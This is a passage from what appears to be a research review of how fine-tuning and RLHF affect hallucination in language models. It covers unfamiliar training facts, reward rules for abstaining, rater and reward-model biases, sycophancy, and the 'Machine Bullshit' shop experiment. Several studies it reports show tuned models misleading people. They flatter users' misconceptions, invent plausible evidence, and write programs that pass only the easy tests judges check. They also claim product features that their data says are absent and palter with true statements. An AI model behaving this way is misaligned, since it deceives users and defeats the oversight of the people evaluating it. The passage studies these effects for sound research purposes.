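Accuracy fell as the share of Unknown questions rose, however long the training lasted. But a set with more Unknown questions also has fewer Known ones to learn from, which could also explain the drop. To test this, Gekhman and colleagues trained models on the same sets with the Unknown questions removed. When they stopped training at the epoch with the best accuracy on a separate set of questions, usually after 5 to 10 epochs, removing the Unknown questions made almost no difference. After 50 epochs, the models trained with the Unknown questions were much less accurate than those trained without them.

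The reason seems to be that the model learns unfamiliar facts slowly. At the early stopping point it could reproduce most of the Known answers in its training set but only a few of the Unknown ones. A linear regression over all the sets and epochs gave

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{kn}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unk}}}{|D|},$$

where $|D|$ is the size of the training set, and $N_{\text{kn}}$ and $N_{\text{unk}}$ are the numbers of Known and Unknown examples that the model has learned so far. The formula accounts for 86% of the variation in test accuracy ($R^2 = 0.86$). For a model that has fully learned a half-Unknown set, it gives 36.9 + 3.65 − 4.15 = 36.4%, compared with a measured 38.8%. For an all-Unknown set it gives 28.6%, compared with a measured 25.8%.

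The fit is therefore only approximate at the extremes. The $R^2$ is also weaker evidence than it would be with independent data points, because the points are successive epochs of the same training runs. The deletion test is more convincing because it compares models that differ in only one respect.

The model also became worse at recalling seven kinds of fact that no training set contained. For example, learning the locations of unfamiliar places made it slightly worse at saying who founded a company. For these seven kinds, the coefficients were 3.2 and −3.0, and the largest drop was about 6 points, compared with about 14 on the kinds of fact used in training.

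The breakdown by category shows which answers the model lost. The table compares training on Unknown questions alone with training on HighlyKnown questions alone:

| Test questions | Unknown only, early stop | Unknown only, 50 epochs | HighlyKnown only, 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 95.6% | 55.8% | 98.4% |
| MaybeKnown | 52.9% | 36.6% | 58.8% |
| WeaklyKnown | 6.5% | 12.2% | 8.5% |
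| Unknown | 0.6% | 3.2% | 0.7% |
| All | 37.5% | 25.8% | 40.0% |

Tuning can make a model give false answers to questions it previously answered correctly. The test set contained 2,464 HighlyKnown questions, which the base model had answered correctly with each of the ten prompts. After 50 epochs of training on Unknown facts, the model got about 1,090 of them wrong, compared with about 40 after the same amount of training on HighlyKnown facts.

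But few developers would train for 50 epochs on only unfamiliar facts. With the natural mixture of categories, 36% of it Unknown, accuracy fell only from 43.5% at the early stop to 41.8% after 50 epochs. The best training set contained only MaybeKnown questions, and accuracy was 43.6% at the early stop and 43.2% after 50 epochs. With only HighlyKnown questions, the figures were 40.5% and 40.0%, because the model did worse on facts that it half knew. Restricting SFT to what a model knows best was therefore not the ideal remedy, even in this experiment.

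### Newer models and invented people

A later study, *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (Dang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), casts doubt on the idea that unfamiliar facts are harmless until late in training. If that were true, developers could mostly ignore such facts, since they rarely train for long. The researchers invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a subject of study, so that they wouldn't have to estimate what a model knows. They taught a base model about 2,000 of these people through further pretraining and kept the other 1,000 unknown. They used half of the 2,000 for tuning and half only for testing.

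Their baseline was a model tuned on questions about known people only. They then replaced one of the four kinds of fact with facts about unknown people and left the other three alone. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model from Alibaba, learning unknown birth years cut accuracy on known birth years from 54.9% to 25.2%. Accuracy on the other three kinds of fact fell by no more than about 3 points. The same thing happened in larger models after a single epoch. The table gives the average loss as a share of the baseline's accuracy:

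| Model, after one epoch | Same kind of fact | Other invented facts | Real-world questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 52% | 3% | 7% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 81% | 2% | 13% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 74% | 3% | 10% |

These losses are hard to reconcile with the harmless early stage in PaLM 2-S. One possible explanation is that the small Qwen model learned new facts faster. After three epochs it could reproduce about half of the unknown facts in its training set, and in both experiments the harm occurred as the model learned such facts. Another is that the model had learned about the invented people only recently and so forgot them more easily. Dang and colleagues repeated the test on Qwen2.5-1.5B with real facts from EntityQuestions, which the model had learned in its original pretraining, and the loss on the same kind of fact was 37%. The invented data may therefore exaggerate the effect, but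 it isn't the only cause.

Dang and colleagues also varied the share of unknown people within one kind of fact, such as birth years. When they kept the remaining known people in the training set, accuracy fell slowly until unknown people dominated. When they removed the known people, so that every birth year in the set was new to the model, accuracy fell steeply even with few such examples. The overall share of new facts in a tuning set may therefore be a poor guide to the harm. A set that is 95% familiar could still reduce accuracy on one subject if everything it contains on that subject is new.

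### Lost facts and learned guessing

In both experiments, models gave wrong answers to questions they had previously been able to answer. John Schulman's argument does not by itself explain these errors, because he expected a network to learn to answer when its knowledge graph lacks the fact.

Gekhman and colleagues acknowledge two possible explanations. The fact may still be in the network while the model writes something else, or training may have erased it, and they did not try to distinguish between the two. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) rebuilt their experiment with only HighlyKnown and Unknown facts and reinterpreted the result as forgetting. *Stick to What You Know* (2026), which compares several remedies, describes this explanation as interference, in which new facts disturb the network's representations of old ones.

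On that account, the tuning creates false statements without necessarily teaching the model anything about when to answer. Any training that stores new facts could have the same effect. Li, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Gradual Learning*, found some loss of knowledge even when the training data contained no unknown facts. They tuned Qwen2-7B and Llama 3 8B only on MaybeKnown questions, then remeasured what each model knew. About 21% of the facts that had been HighlyKnown to Qwen2 dropped to a lower category, as did about 14% of those that had been HighlyKnown to Llama 3. Part of this is noise, because some facts change category between two measurements of an untuned model, but Li and colleagues attribute a significant portion to the training.

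When Gekhman and colleagues replaced the Unknown answers in the half-Unknown set with "I don't know", the result fit both a learned habit of guessing and the interference account. With the original answers, the model's accuracy fell from 43.0% at the early stop to 38.8% after 50 epochs. With the replacements, its accuracy on the questions it chose to answer was 61.8% at both points. The interference account also predicts no decline here, because the relabelled set gives the model no new facts to store.

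The invented people provide better evidence. Dang and colleagues trained a model on puzzles about unknown people, such as whether someone's birth year is odd, and then tested it on variants of each puzzle about known people. Compared with training on known people, accuracy fell by

- 25.6% on the original puzzle
- 18.8% on the same puzzle with slightly changed wording
- 16.6% on a different puzzle in similar words, such as whether the year is even
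- 6.7% on the same puzzle in quite different words
- 5.9% on a different puzzle in different words.

The damage followed the wording of the question much more closely than its meaning. If the model had learned a general rule to answer without knowledge, rewording the question should have made little difference. The model seems to have learned something narrower, perhaps that the name in a question of this form doesn't help to predict the answer. Dang and colleagues found that models trained on unknown people did give less attention weight to the tokens of the name. *PRISM* reports a related finding by Ghosal and colleagues from 2024, in which tuning on poorly stored facts suppressed cues about the particular subject and led to generic, plausible answers even when the model held the right one. "Educator", for a little-known politician, would be an answer of this kind.

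Attention is probably not the full explanation. When Dang and colleagues penalized changes in attention, accuracy on real-world questions recovered considerably, even though attention to the names in those questions fell further than it had without the penalty.

They also tried ending the training with familiar facts. When known people made up 20% of the training data, all placed at the end, the model was almost as accurate as one tuned only on known people. Mixing the same examples evenly through the training worked less well. The test questions were about other people, so the final examples can't have retaught those answers. In this experiment, at least, much of the missing knowledge must still have been in the network. A gap between what the model knows and what it answers explains this result better than erasure does.

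### The blind guess

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, studied what a tuned model does with questions that the base model could not answer either. They propose that it makes a "blind guess". When a training question is unfamiliar, nothing in the network connects it with its answer, so the model struggles to reduce its loss by getting that answer right. It can still reduce the loss by learning what answers to unfamiliar questions are like in general. In symbols, it learns

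$$P_{\text{unf}} = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{(x_i, s_i) \in \mathcal{D}_{\text{unf}}} \mathcal{L}(P, s_i),$$

where $\mathcal{D}_{\text{unf}}$ is the set of unfamiliar training examples, $x_i$ is a question, $s_i$ is the answer to imitate or the reward rule, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss. The guess $P$ is the same for every question. In SFT the best $P$ copies the frequencies of the answers in the unfamiliar examples. For unknown birthdays, it would be an even spread over the calendar, the same as for Leo Gao's ideal imitator.

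Kang and colleagues tuned Llama 2 7B on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions with answers A to D. They arranged the training data so that the correct answers to familiar questions were spread evenly across the four letters, while those to unfamiliar questions were half B and half C. As the test questions became less familiar, the tuned model's probabilities moved towards half B and half C. When the correct answers to all the training questions were spread evenly, the probabilities moved towards a quarter for each letter. The result is persuasive because neither facts about the world nor a preference for a confident tone would lead a model to favor B and C.

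They also used TriviaQA, a set of short general-knowledge questions, and measured how unfamiliar each one was by how many of 12 answers from the base model were wrong. They tuned the model on three versions of the labels:

- With the correct answer to every question, the model gave more and more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar.
- With "I don't know" as the answer to every unfamiliar question, it said "I don't know" more and more often instead.
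- With the same number of "I don't know" labels placed at random, it abstained about equally often on familiar and unfamiliar questions.

The random-label control shows that the phrase had to be attached to questions the model could not answer; seeing it often was not enough to make the model cautious. For the second version to work, the network must also have some usable sign that a question is unfamiliar. Methods that train models to abstain rely on that sign.

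The experiment shows that the labels on unfamiliar examples determine whether the tuned model asserts a falsehood or abstains. It does not show that SFT on correct answers made the model's answers to these questions any worse, because the base model, by definition, mostly failed on them before tuning. So ordinary SFT, in which the writers always answer, leaves an existing error in place and trains the model to state it.

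### Rewards for guessing and abstaining

The same account applies to reinforcement learning, where the blind guess is whichever response earns the most reward on unfamiliar questions. Kang and colleagues compared two reward rules. Both gave 2 points for a correct answer and took away 3 for a wrong one. The first also took away 3 for abstaining, while the second gave an abstention 0. If the model has probability $p$ of being right, an answer earns on average

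$$2p - 3(1-p) = 5p - 3.$$

Under the first rule, an abstention scores −3, so answering is better whenever $5p > 0$, and even a wild guess is better than abstaining. Under the second, an abstention scores 0, so answering is better only when $5p - 3 > 0$, or $p > 0.6$. A model that is 50% sure would score −0.5 on average by answering. This is the scoring rule of Kalai and colleagues with a threshold of 0.6, since the penalty for a wrong answer is 1.5 times the reward for a right one.

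As questions became less familiar, models trained under the first rule guessed at random and models trained under the second abstained. In this experiment, changing one number in the reward was enough to reverse the model's behaviour. This supports Goldberg's view that reinforcement learning can reduce invention if the scores are right.

In practice, a reward model often scores the answers, and it may also lack the relevant facts. Kang and colleagues trained reward models to predict whether an answer was correct. The models learned to rate unfamiliar answers in general as correct if all the unfamiliar answers in their training data were correct, and as false if they were all false.

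They then looked at how this affects longer texts, in this case biographies and plots of films and books. One reward model learned from texts written by GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model. The other learned from texts written by Llama 2 7B, the model on which both reward models and the writer were based. The scores came from FActScore, an automatic tool that splits a text into single claims and checks each against retrieved documents. A true claim again earned 2 points and a false one −3. The reward model trained on GPT-3.5's texts greatly overrated unfamiliar claims. The other did not, because Llama 2's own claims about unfamiliar subjects are mostly false and it learned to give such claims low scores.

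| Share of claims that were true | Biographies | Plots |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 47% | 45% |
| Reinforcement learning, reward model trained on GPT-3.5's texts | 53% | 54% |
| Reinforcement learning, reward model trained on Llama 2's texts | 64% | 80% |

The last of these models did better because it made fewer false claims, with about as many true ones as before. When asked about the little-known series *Sam and Friends*, the SFT model described a furry yellow dog and its owner, while this model wrote only that it was a series of short films with puppets. So a mismatch of knowledge can come from the reward model as well as from the example answers. But even training with the worse reward model gave better results than SFT alone, which is evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning generally makes models less truthful.

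Kang and colleagues note that their account applies to questions that are entirely unfamiliar to the model, while many real questions are partly familiar. They also tuned each model for one narrow task, such as writing biographies, which is easier to control than the general tuning that produces an assistant.

### Biographies from better sources

A more realistic question is whether a developer should tune a model on the most accurate text available. Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) tested this with Llama 2 7B in *FLAME*. They had the base model write training biographies of 500 people, both from memory and with retrieved documents. They then used FActScore to check the tuned models' biographies of 183 other people.

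| Source of the biographies | Share of claims that were true | True claims per biography | False claims per biography |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, from memory | 39.1% | 14.4 | 22.0 |
| Base model, with documents | 55.4% | 18.6 | 15.9 |
| SFT on the texts from memory | 37.9% | 13.4 | 21.8 |
| SFT on the texts with documents | 35.7% | 13.5 | 23.7 |
| DPO towards the more accurate of its own texts | 41.6% | 15.4 | 20.7 |
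| DPO towards the texts with documents | 23.5% | 12.7 | 34.9 |

The model trained on the more accurate texts was less accurate. With SFT the gap is only 2.2 points, or about two extra false claims per biography, which is weak evidence with 183 people. SFT on the model's own texts barely changed the number of false claims, so most of the errors in either tuned model were there before tuning.

The effect of DPO was far larger. In each training pair, Lin and colleagues used a text written with documents as the preferred answer and one written from memory as the rejected answer. The tuned model then made about 13 more false claims per biography than the base model, and slightly fewer true ones. Its biographies were longer, but length alone would have added true claims too. DPO probably pushed the model towards the kind of specific details found in documents, which it had no means of getting right.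 Preference tuning can therefore suffer from a capability mismatch even if every preferred answer is more truthful than the rejected one. DPO improved accuracy when the model wrote both answers from memory and Lin and colleagues used FActScore to choose the preferred one.

Lin and colleagues turned this into a repair for general tuning, which they applied to Llama 2 70B. Their ordinary procedure was SFT on 3,200 requests with answers written by people, followed by DPO for helpfulness. In the repaired version, the model first sorted requests by whether they called for facts. For those that did, the SFT examples came from the base model's own answers instead of people's. The DPO stage then received additional pairs in which the preferred answer was the more accurate one, according to an automatic fact-checker. The table includes two wider collections of factual requests, Alpaca Fact and FAVA:

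| Share of claims that were true | Biographies | Alpaca Fact | FAVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT and DPO | 42.3% | 41.6% | 52.9% |
| Repaired SFT, ordinary DPO | 46.3% | 43.9% | 55.0% |
| Repaired SFT and DPO | 47.9% | 48.7% | 58.9% |

On biographies, the full repair gained 5.6 points, 4.0 of which came from changing the SFT examples. On the other two collections, the additional preference pairs contributed more. Lin and colleagues also found no loss of helpfulness, since a judging model rated the repaired model's answers better 51.2% of the time.

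It's less clear that the SFT change works by avoiding unknown facts, because answers written by people and answers written by the base model also differ in style and length. The base model, given examples in its prompt, made 15.3 true and 13.5 false claims per biography. After SFT on people's answers, it made 21.1 true and 26.8 false claims. After SFT with its own answers to factual requests, it made 19.9 true and 19.5 false claims, so some of the improvement may come from making fewer claims.

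Ordinary DPO then raised the number of false claims per biography from 26.8 to 35.0. The model judged its own answers for helpfulness, with no human raters, so the result concerns a preference for long, detailed answers and not people's willingness to accept falsehoods. On Alpaca Fact, however, the same step raised the share of true claims from 38.6% to 41.6%. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) still describes the effect of RLHF on hallucination as debated.

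### Unknown facts in real tuning sets

We can't say how much hallucination in actual assistants comes from capability mismatch without knowing how many unfamiliar facts their tuning sets contain. The available figures come from trivia collections. In EntityQuestions, 36% of the questions were Unknown to PaLM 2-S. In the training questions that Li and colleagues used, about 42% were Unknown to Qwen2-7B and about 40% to Llama 3 8B. These collections contain many obscure people and places, while a general tuning set also includes requests for code, summaries and advice, which may involve few facts.

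Counting unfamiliar facts in such a set is difficult. Gekhman and colleagues ran the model more than 15 million times to sort their short questions. They say the method would need changes to handle long answers, which may mix familiar and unfamiliar claims in one paragraph. They also left out the varied instructions that developers normally mix in, because these would have introduced new facts they could not control. *Stick to What You Know* cites a 2025 study by Wu and colleagues that judged more realistic instruction data claim by claim and found more hallucination after tuning on unknown facts.

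Developers may also have reduced the problem since 2024. According to Gekhman and colleagues, Meta drew on this research when it tuned Llama 3 and kept the examples in line with what the model had learned in pretraining. Where developers do this, unfamiliar facts should explain less of the remaining hallucination. The risk is greater for a company that tunes a model on its own product catalogue. The training set may be small, but nearly all the product facts in it would be new to the model. In the experiments with invented people, that arrangement did the most damage.

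## What human raters and reward models prefer

Preference tuning trains a model to give the answers its judges prefer, so its effect on hallucination depends on whether they prefer confident falsehoods to hedged answers. Several groups have measured such preferences in people and in reward models, and some have also trained language models on the judgements.

### Three faults

A judge can favor an unsupported answer for different reasons, which discussions of hallucination often treat as one. Suppose a customer asks a shop's AI assistant whether a cheap phone supports 5G, and the assistant wrongly says yes.

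- The assistant may have no information about the phone and be guessing. Only this fault is a capability mismatch.
- It may have a data sheet that says no, but agree because the customer seems to hope for a yes. This is sycophancy, the main example of what the 2023 survey called belief misalignment.
- It may say yes about every phone, whatever the data sheet contains. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, take their name for this fault from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used "bullshit" for speech produced with indifference to truth.

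A single wrong "yes" looks the same in all three cases, so to tell them apart a researcher has to vary what the assistant knows and what the customer wants, and see which one changes the answer. The cases also need different remedies. Choosing training examples that fit the model's knowledge may reduce guessing, but it won't help a model that already has the right answer but gives a different one.

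### Errors that crowd raters miss

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested how well ratings reflect errors. They collected 900 news summaries, product descriptions and answers to "how to" questions, most of them written by four language models. One group of crowdworkers checked each text for ten kinds of error, such as repetition, factual mistakes and refusing a reasonable request. A separate group gave each text an overall score from 1 to 5, using their own standards.

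A regression of the scores on the errors showed that refusals lowered scores the most. Factual errors and misstatements of the user's own material also lowered them, but by much less. If raters treat "I don't know" as a refusal, they may mark it down more than an invented answer. However, the models could usually do these tasks, so most refusals were needless and deserved a low score.

In a second experiment, hidden instructions made the models write in different styles. Crowdworkers again marked errors, and Hosking and colleagues checked a sample of 300 texts themselves. The table gives the share of texts in which each group found a factual error:

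| Hidden instruction | Crowdworkers | Hosking and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Crowdworkers missed errors in every style, but the gap between the errors present and the errors they found was 5 points for cautious texts and 22 for authoritative ones. They found the fewest errors in the authoritative texts, although these contained about twice as many as the cautious ones. They were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but many probably didn't check thoroughly, since they earned 60 pence for each pair of texts.

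The true error rates are less certain than the gap. A sample of 300 gives about 60 texts per style, so the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% is two or three texts. The people who checked the texts also knew what the experiment was about. Cautious texts were often shorter, so they contained fewer statements that could be wrong.

Raters also gave higher overall scores to texts that a third group found more assertive, with a correlation of 0.68. Good answers may sound more assured, so the correlation doesn't show that an assertive tone raised the scores. The cautious instruction also raised refusals from 3.5% to 24%, and raters would dislike refusals in any tone.

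Hosking and colleagues did not train a model on these ratings. They compared Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta tuned with RLHF, with Command 52B, which Cohere tuned on preference scores by another method. For the same quality rating, Llama's texts were more assertive. The models also differ in size, data and maker, so they rightly call this evidence preliminary.

### Long answers

The same raters preferred longer texts, up to the point where they became repetitive. This preference can increase the number of false statements even if raters don't prefer false ones, because a longer answer contains more statements that could be wrong.

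Hosking and colleagues also cite a 2023 study in which Kabir and colleagues compared ChatGPT's answers to programming questions with human answers. Participants preferred ChatGPT's answers 39% of the time, although 52% of ChatGPT's answers contained errors. Kabir and colleagues attributed this preference to the answers' wordy, chatty style.

Training can amplify the preference for long answers. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment by Singhal and colleagues in which a reward model was trained on users' votes on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. The language model trained against it wrote long answers of lower quality. The helpfulness stage in *FLAME*, which added false claims to biographies, may be another example. But length is a poor proxy for error *rates*. In data from Hosking and colleagues,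 crowdworkers marked more factual errors in the shortest and longest texts than in those of medium length.

### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy became better known in 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that flattered users too much. The main early study of it is Anthropic's *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), which first showed that five assistants would abandon or withhold correct answers. In one test, the researchers attributed famous poems to the wrong poet and asked the assistants to analyze them. They used only poems whose real author the assistant could name when asked, but the assistants still frequently repeated the mistake. This is a fairly pure example of the second fault, because the assistants demonstrably had the right answer.

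Sharma and colleagues tested whether human judgements encourage models to agree with users. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from a public dataset of crowdworker preferences collected by Anthropic. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's beliefs. The researchers then used a statistical model to estimate how much each feature affected the rater's choice. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, but the effects were small. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be preferred.

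Tuning can amplify even a small preference, including one for truth, as the earlier formula showed. The outcome therefore depends on how often agreement and truth conflict.

Sharma and colleagues created such conflicts with 266 misconceptions. In each case, a user stated the misconception and asked for a comment, and the judge chose between an answer that agreed and one that corrected the user. To strengthen the agreeing answers, the researchers generated 4,096 attempts at each and kept the one that a reward model scored highest.

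The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored an answer that agreed with a user's misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. Part of this probably reflects a preference for detail, because the correction came without any explanation. When the correction also explained why the user was wrong, it usually scored higher. For the hardest misconceptions, the agreeing answer still scored higher 45% of the time. Claude 2 had rated these misconceptions the most likely to be true, so the reward model may have made those errors because it lacked the relevant knowledge.

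Crowdworkers also compared answers that agreed with a misconception to answers that corrected it and explained why. They usually preferred the correction, but less often as the misconceptions became harder. They had no internet access and did not hold the misconceptions themselves. Someone who did might be more pleased by an answer that agreed with them.

More recent work supports a modest version of the finding. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) cites a 2026 study by Cheng and colleagues, who found sycophancy more often in preferred answers than in rejected ones across four datasets, though the differences were small. *From Preference Data to Personalization* also regraded three collections of human preferences, including the one Sharma and colleagues used, and checked whether the user was right, which earlier audits had not done. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating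 on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. An audit that counts all agreement as sycophancy will therefore overstate the problem.

### Reward models and stated confidence

A reward model may also have biases that no rater had. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, looked for one using RewardBench, a standard test set for reward models. They made two copies of each answer that differed only in a stated confidence out of ten, picked at random from 0 to 3 for one copy and from 7 to 10 for the other. Reward models consistently gave the higher score to the copy with high confidence, even when the test set marks the answer as worse.

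Human raters may not have caused this. Preference datasets generally contain no such confidence lines, as Leng and colleagues point out, so the reward models were applying what they had learned to a format that was rare in their training data. They may have treated "Confidence: 9" as another sign of an assured tone, or simply as a high score.

Leng and colleagues then trained two language models, Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B, against ordinary reward models using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning method in RLHF. They summarise the result as worse calibration, but their figures are more mixed. When the models answered directly, without writing out their reasoning, expected calibration error (ECE) rose on five of the six test sets for Mistral but fell on four of the six for Llama.

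A closer look at the numbers partly resolves this. If a model is overconfident throughout, its ECE is its average confidence minus its accuracy, so adding accuracy to ECE recovers the average confidence. The table does this for Llama on four of the test sets, before and after PPO:

| Test set | Accuracy | ECE | Implied average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 71.8% → 76.4% | 0.208 → 0.173 | 92.6% → 93.7% |
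| SciQ (school science) | 87.3% → 91.1% | 0.093 → 0.068 | 96.6% → 97.9% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 41.1% → 46.5% | 0.461 → 0.425 | 87.3% → 89.0% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 12.2% → 11.0% | 0.861 → 0.884 | 98.3% → 99.4% |

By the same calculation, PPO raised both models' stated confidence on all six test sets, as the bias in the reward models would predict, but always by less than 2 points. Llama's accuracy usually rose by more, so the gap between its confidence and accuracy narrowed. Both models were already very overconfident before any preference tuning.

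Leng and colleagues also tried to remove the bias. In one version, they adjusted the reward during training to

$$r = \hat r + 2(\hat r - \bar r)(s - 0.5),$$

where $\hat r$ is the score of the answer without its confidence line, $\bar r$ is a running average of such scores, and $s$ is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. An answer that scores 1 point above average gains 0.8 points if the model states a confidence of 0.9, and an answer 1 point below average loses 0.8. High confidence now pays only when the answer is good, at least according to the reward model.

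On CommonsenseQA, this cut Llama's ECE to 0.046 at almost the same accuracy as ordinary PPO. But the model gave a right answer more confidence than a wrong one only about 58% of the time, the same as before preference tuning, where 50% would mean its confidence carried no information. The model had learned to express less confidence overall, but it was no better at telling which of its answers were wrong, so users could not use its confidence to discard wrong answers any more reliably than before.

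### From a biased judge to a biased model

An audit of judges can't establish that tuning on their judgements makes a model hallucinate more. Suppose a judge can't tell which answers are right and always picks the more confident of two, and the model sounds confident in 90% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. Given one right and one wrong answer, the judge picks the right one 63% of the time because only that one sounds confident (0.9 × 0.7), and the wrong one 3% of the time for the same reason (0.3 × 0.1). If the judge chooses at random in the remaining cases, the right answer wins 80% of the time overall. This preference for confidence would favour right answers at first, but would stop doing so once tuning had taught the model to sound confident about everything.

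The effect of a percentage also depends on whether it describes human raters or a reward model's scores. If 45% of human raters choose a falsehood on some question, the majority still favours the truth, and tuning will push the language model towards it. A reward model gives each answer a fixed score, so if it scores the falsehood higher on 45% of questions, tuning will push the language model towards the falsehood on each of those, however narrow the margin.

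Sharma and colleagues found that a reward model's effect on sycophancy can be hard to predict. When they used Claude 2's reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers from an earlier Claude model, the chosen answers repeated users' mistakes less often than the unselected ones. But repetition of users' mistakes increased during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2. The same reward model was associated with opposite results, although the starting models and prompts also differed, so this isn't a clean comparison of methods. Some sycophancy was present before the reinforcement learning began, so pretraining or SFT had contributed to it.

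### Training for approval

Wen and colleagues measured how training a model for approval affects people's judgement. They used two tasks with known answers. In the first, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote a program to solve a problem. The models were Llama 2 7B and DeepSeek-Coder-7B. Each had first undergone supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on its task.

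Wen and colleagues used rewards that imitated human judges. For the reading task, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments and one trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers. For the programming task, they had noticed that people usually check code with a few simple tests, so they rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests for the problem. After training, 35 experienced readers and 10 students of computing or electronics judged the answers without knowing which model had produced them. They had three minutes for each argument and ten for each program.

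| | Reading, verdicts on arguments | Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the share of answers people approved | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Wrong answers that people accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
| Judgements that were mistaken | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The share of correct answers barely changed. With the first reward model, people did worse than chance. They took no less care, since they used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after tuning, and spent slightly longer on the tuned model's programs.

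In this experiment, approval training left the number of wrong answers about the same but made them harder to catch. The reading model invented evidence, including quotations, both before and after training. Before training, the invented evidence was sometimes irrelevant or absurd, and an argument could switch from defending one answer to defending the other. After training, the arguments were consistent and the evidence looked plausible. One invented passage listed studies and sums of money to support a wrong answer about academic publishing, and a reader took the statistics as proof. The findings about invented evidence come from examples and readers' comments, so they don't show whether the model invented evidence more often after training.

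The experiment fits the second reading of "tuning causes hallucination", that tuning makes existing errors sound certain, better than the first. Capability mismatch plays a part, because the model often couldn't work out the right answer from the passage. But the change came from a reward the model could get by making an unsound argument, and training examples with unfamiliar facts had nothing to do with it.

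### Training for satisfaction

*Machine Bullshit* offers the clearest evidence that preference tuning can create unsupported statements. Its main experiment is a simulated shop, much like the phone example. The assistant sees a table of product features, while the customer sees only prices and asks for a certain feature. Liang and colleagues varied what the table contained about the cheapest product, so that it had the feature, lacked it, or had no entry for it. They compared models before and after RLHF aimed at the customer's immediate satisfaction, which a customer can report before discovering whether the product works as promised. The figures are for Llama-3-8B:

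| What the assistant's table contained | Claimed the feature was present | Was uncertain | Said it was absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% → 97.8% | 8.8% → 1.0% | 3.7% → 1.2% |
| No entry | 20.9% → 84.5% | 62.3% → 9.7% | 16.8% → 5.8% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% → 67.9% | 26.3% → 6.3% | 61.9% → 25.8% |

The middle row resembles hallucination most closely. With no information about the feature, the tuned model claimed it was present 84.5% of the time, four times as often as before tuning. The untuned model had expressed uncertainty in 62.3% of the same cases, so ignorance alone doesn't explain the change. The model could recognise that an entry was missing, and tuning stopped it from saying so. In the bottom row, the tuned model usually contradicted a table it had been given, which a lack of knowledge can't explain.

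To measure indifference to truth, Liang and colleagues compare what a model believes with what it claims. They estimate belief $p$ as the probability that the model gives to a statement in a multiple-choice question, and record the claim $y$ as 1 if the model says the statement is true and 0 if it says it is false. Their index is

$$\text{BI} = 1 - |r(p, y)|,$$

where $r$ is the correlation between the two. Take four statements with beliefs of 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1. A model that affirms the first two and denies the others has $r = 1$ and an index of 0. One that affirms the first and third has $r = 0$ and an index of 1. One that denies the first two and affirms the others has $r = -1$ and again an index of 0, because systematic lying also depends on what the liar believes. An honest mistake scores low as well, since the claim follows a belief that happens to be wrong.

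RLHF raised the index by 0.285. According to Liang and colleagues, the model's beliefs had not become much less accurate, but its claims followed them less. The index can therefore distinguish a guess that follows the model's own best estimate from sycophancy and indifference, which the usual counts of false statements can't do. It can't distinguish sycophancy from indifference. If a model always agrees with its users, and their opinions are unrelated to the facts, its claims will be unrelated to its beliefs and the index will be 1. Liang and colleagues accept this because they class sycophancy as a form of bullshit.

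The simulated shop is a harsh test because the customer wants one particular answer, the model is rewarded before the customer can be disappointed, and the model was trained for this setting. RLHF increased four kinds of misleading language by 27% to 58% in the shop, compared with 8% to 10% across 2,400 scenarios with other kinds of assistant and 4% to 10% on political questions. These figures also depend on a language model's labels for fuzzy categories such as "empty rhetoric", on which human judges agreed with one another only slightly more than chance.

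Paltering, the use of true statements to mislead, increased most in the shop. For example, a model might praise an investment fund's past returns and leave out its risks. After RLHF, paltering also harmed customers' choices more than any other kind of misleading language the study measured. A fact-checker who counts false claims would miss it, so tuning for satisfaction can make a model less honest in ways that hallucination rates don't measure.

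### Better-informed judges

If flawed judgements cause the problem, better ones should reduce it, and some evidence suggests they do. When Wen and colleagues repeated their training but rewarded models for being correct instead of seeming correct, the models gave more correct answers, and their remaining errors misled people far less often. Sharma and colleagues made a similar comparison on their hardest misconceptions, using a judge to pick the best of 4,096 answers from a model told to be sycophantic. About 75% of the chosen answers were sycophantic when the judge was Claude 2's reward model, compared with about 25% when it was an ideal judge that always preferred the truth.

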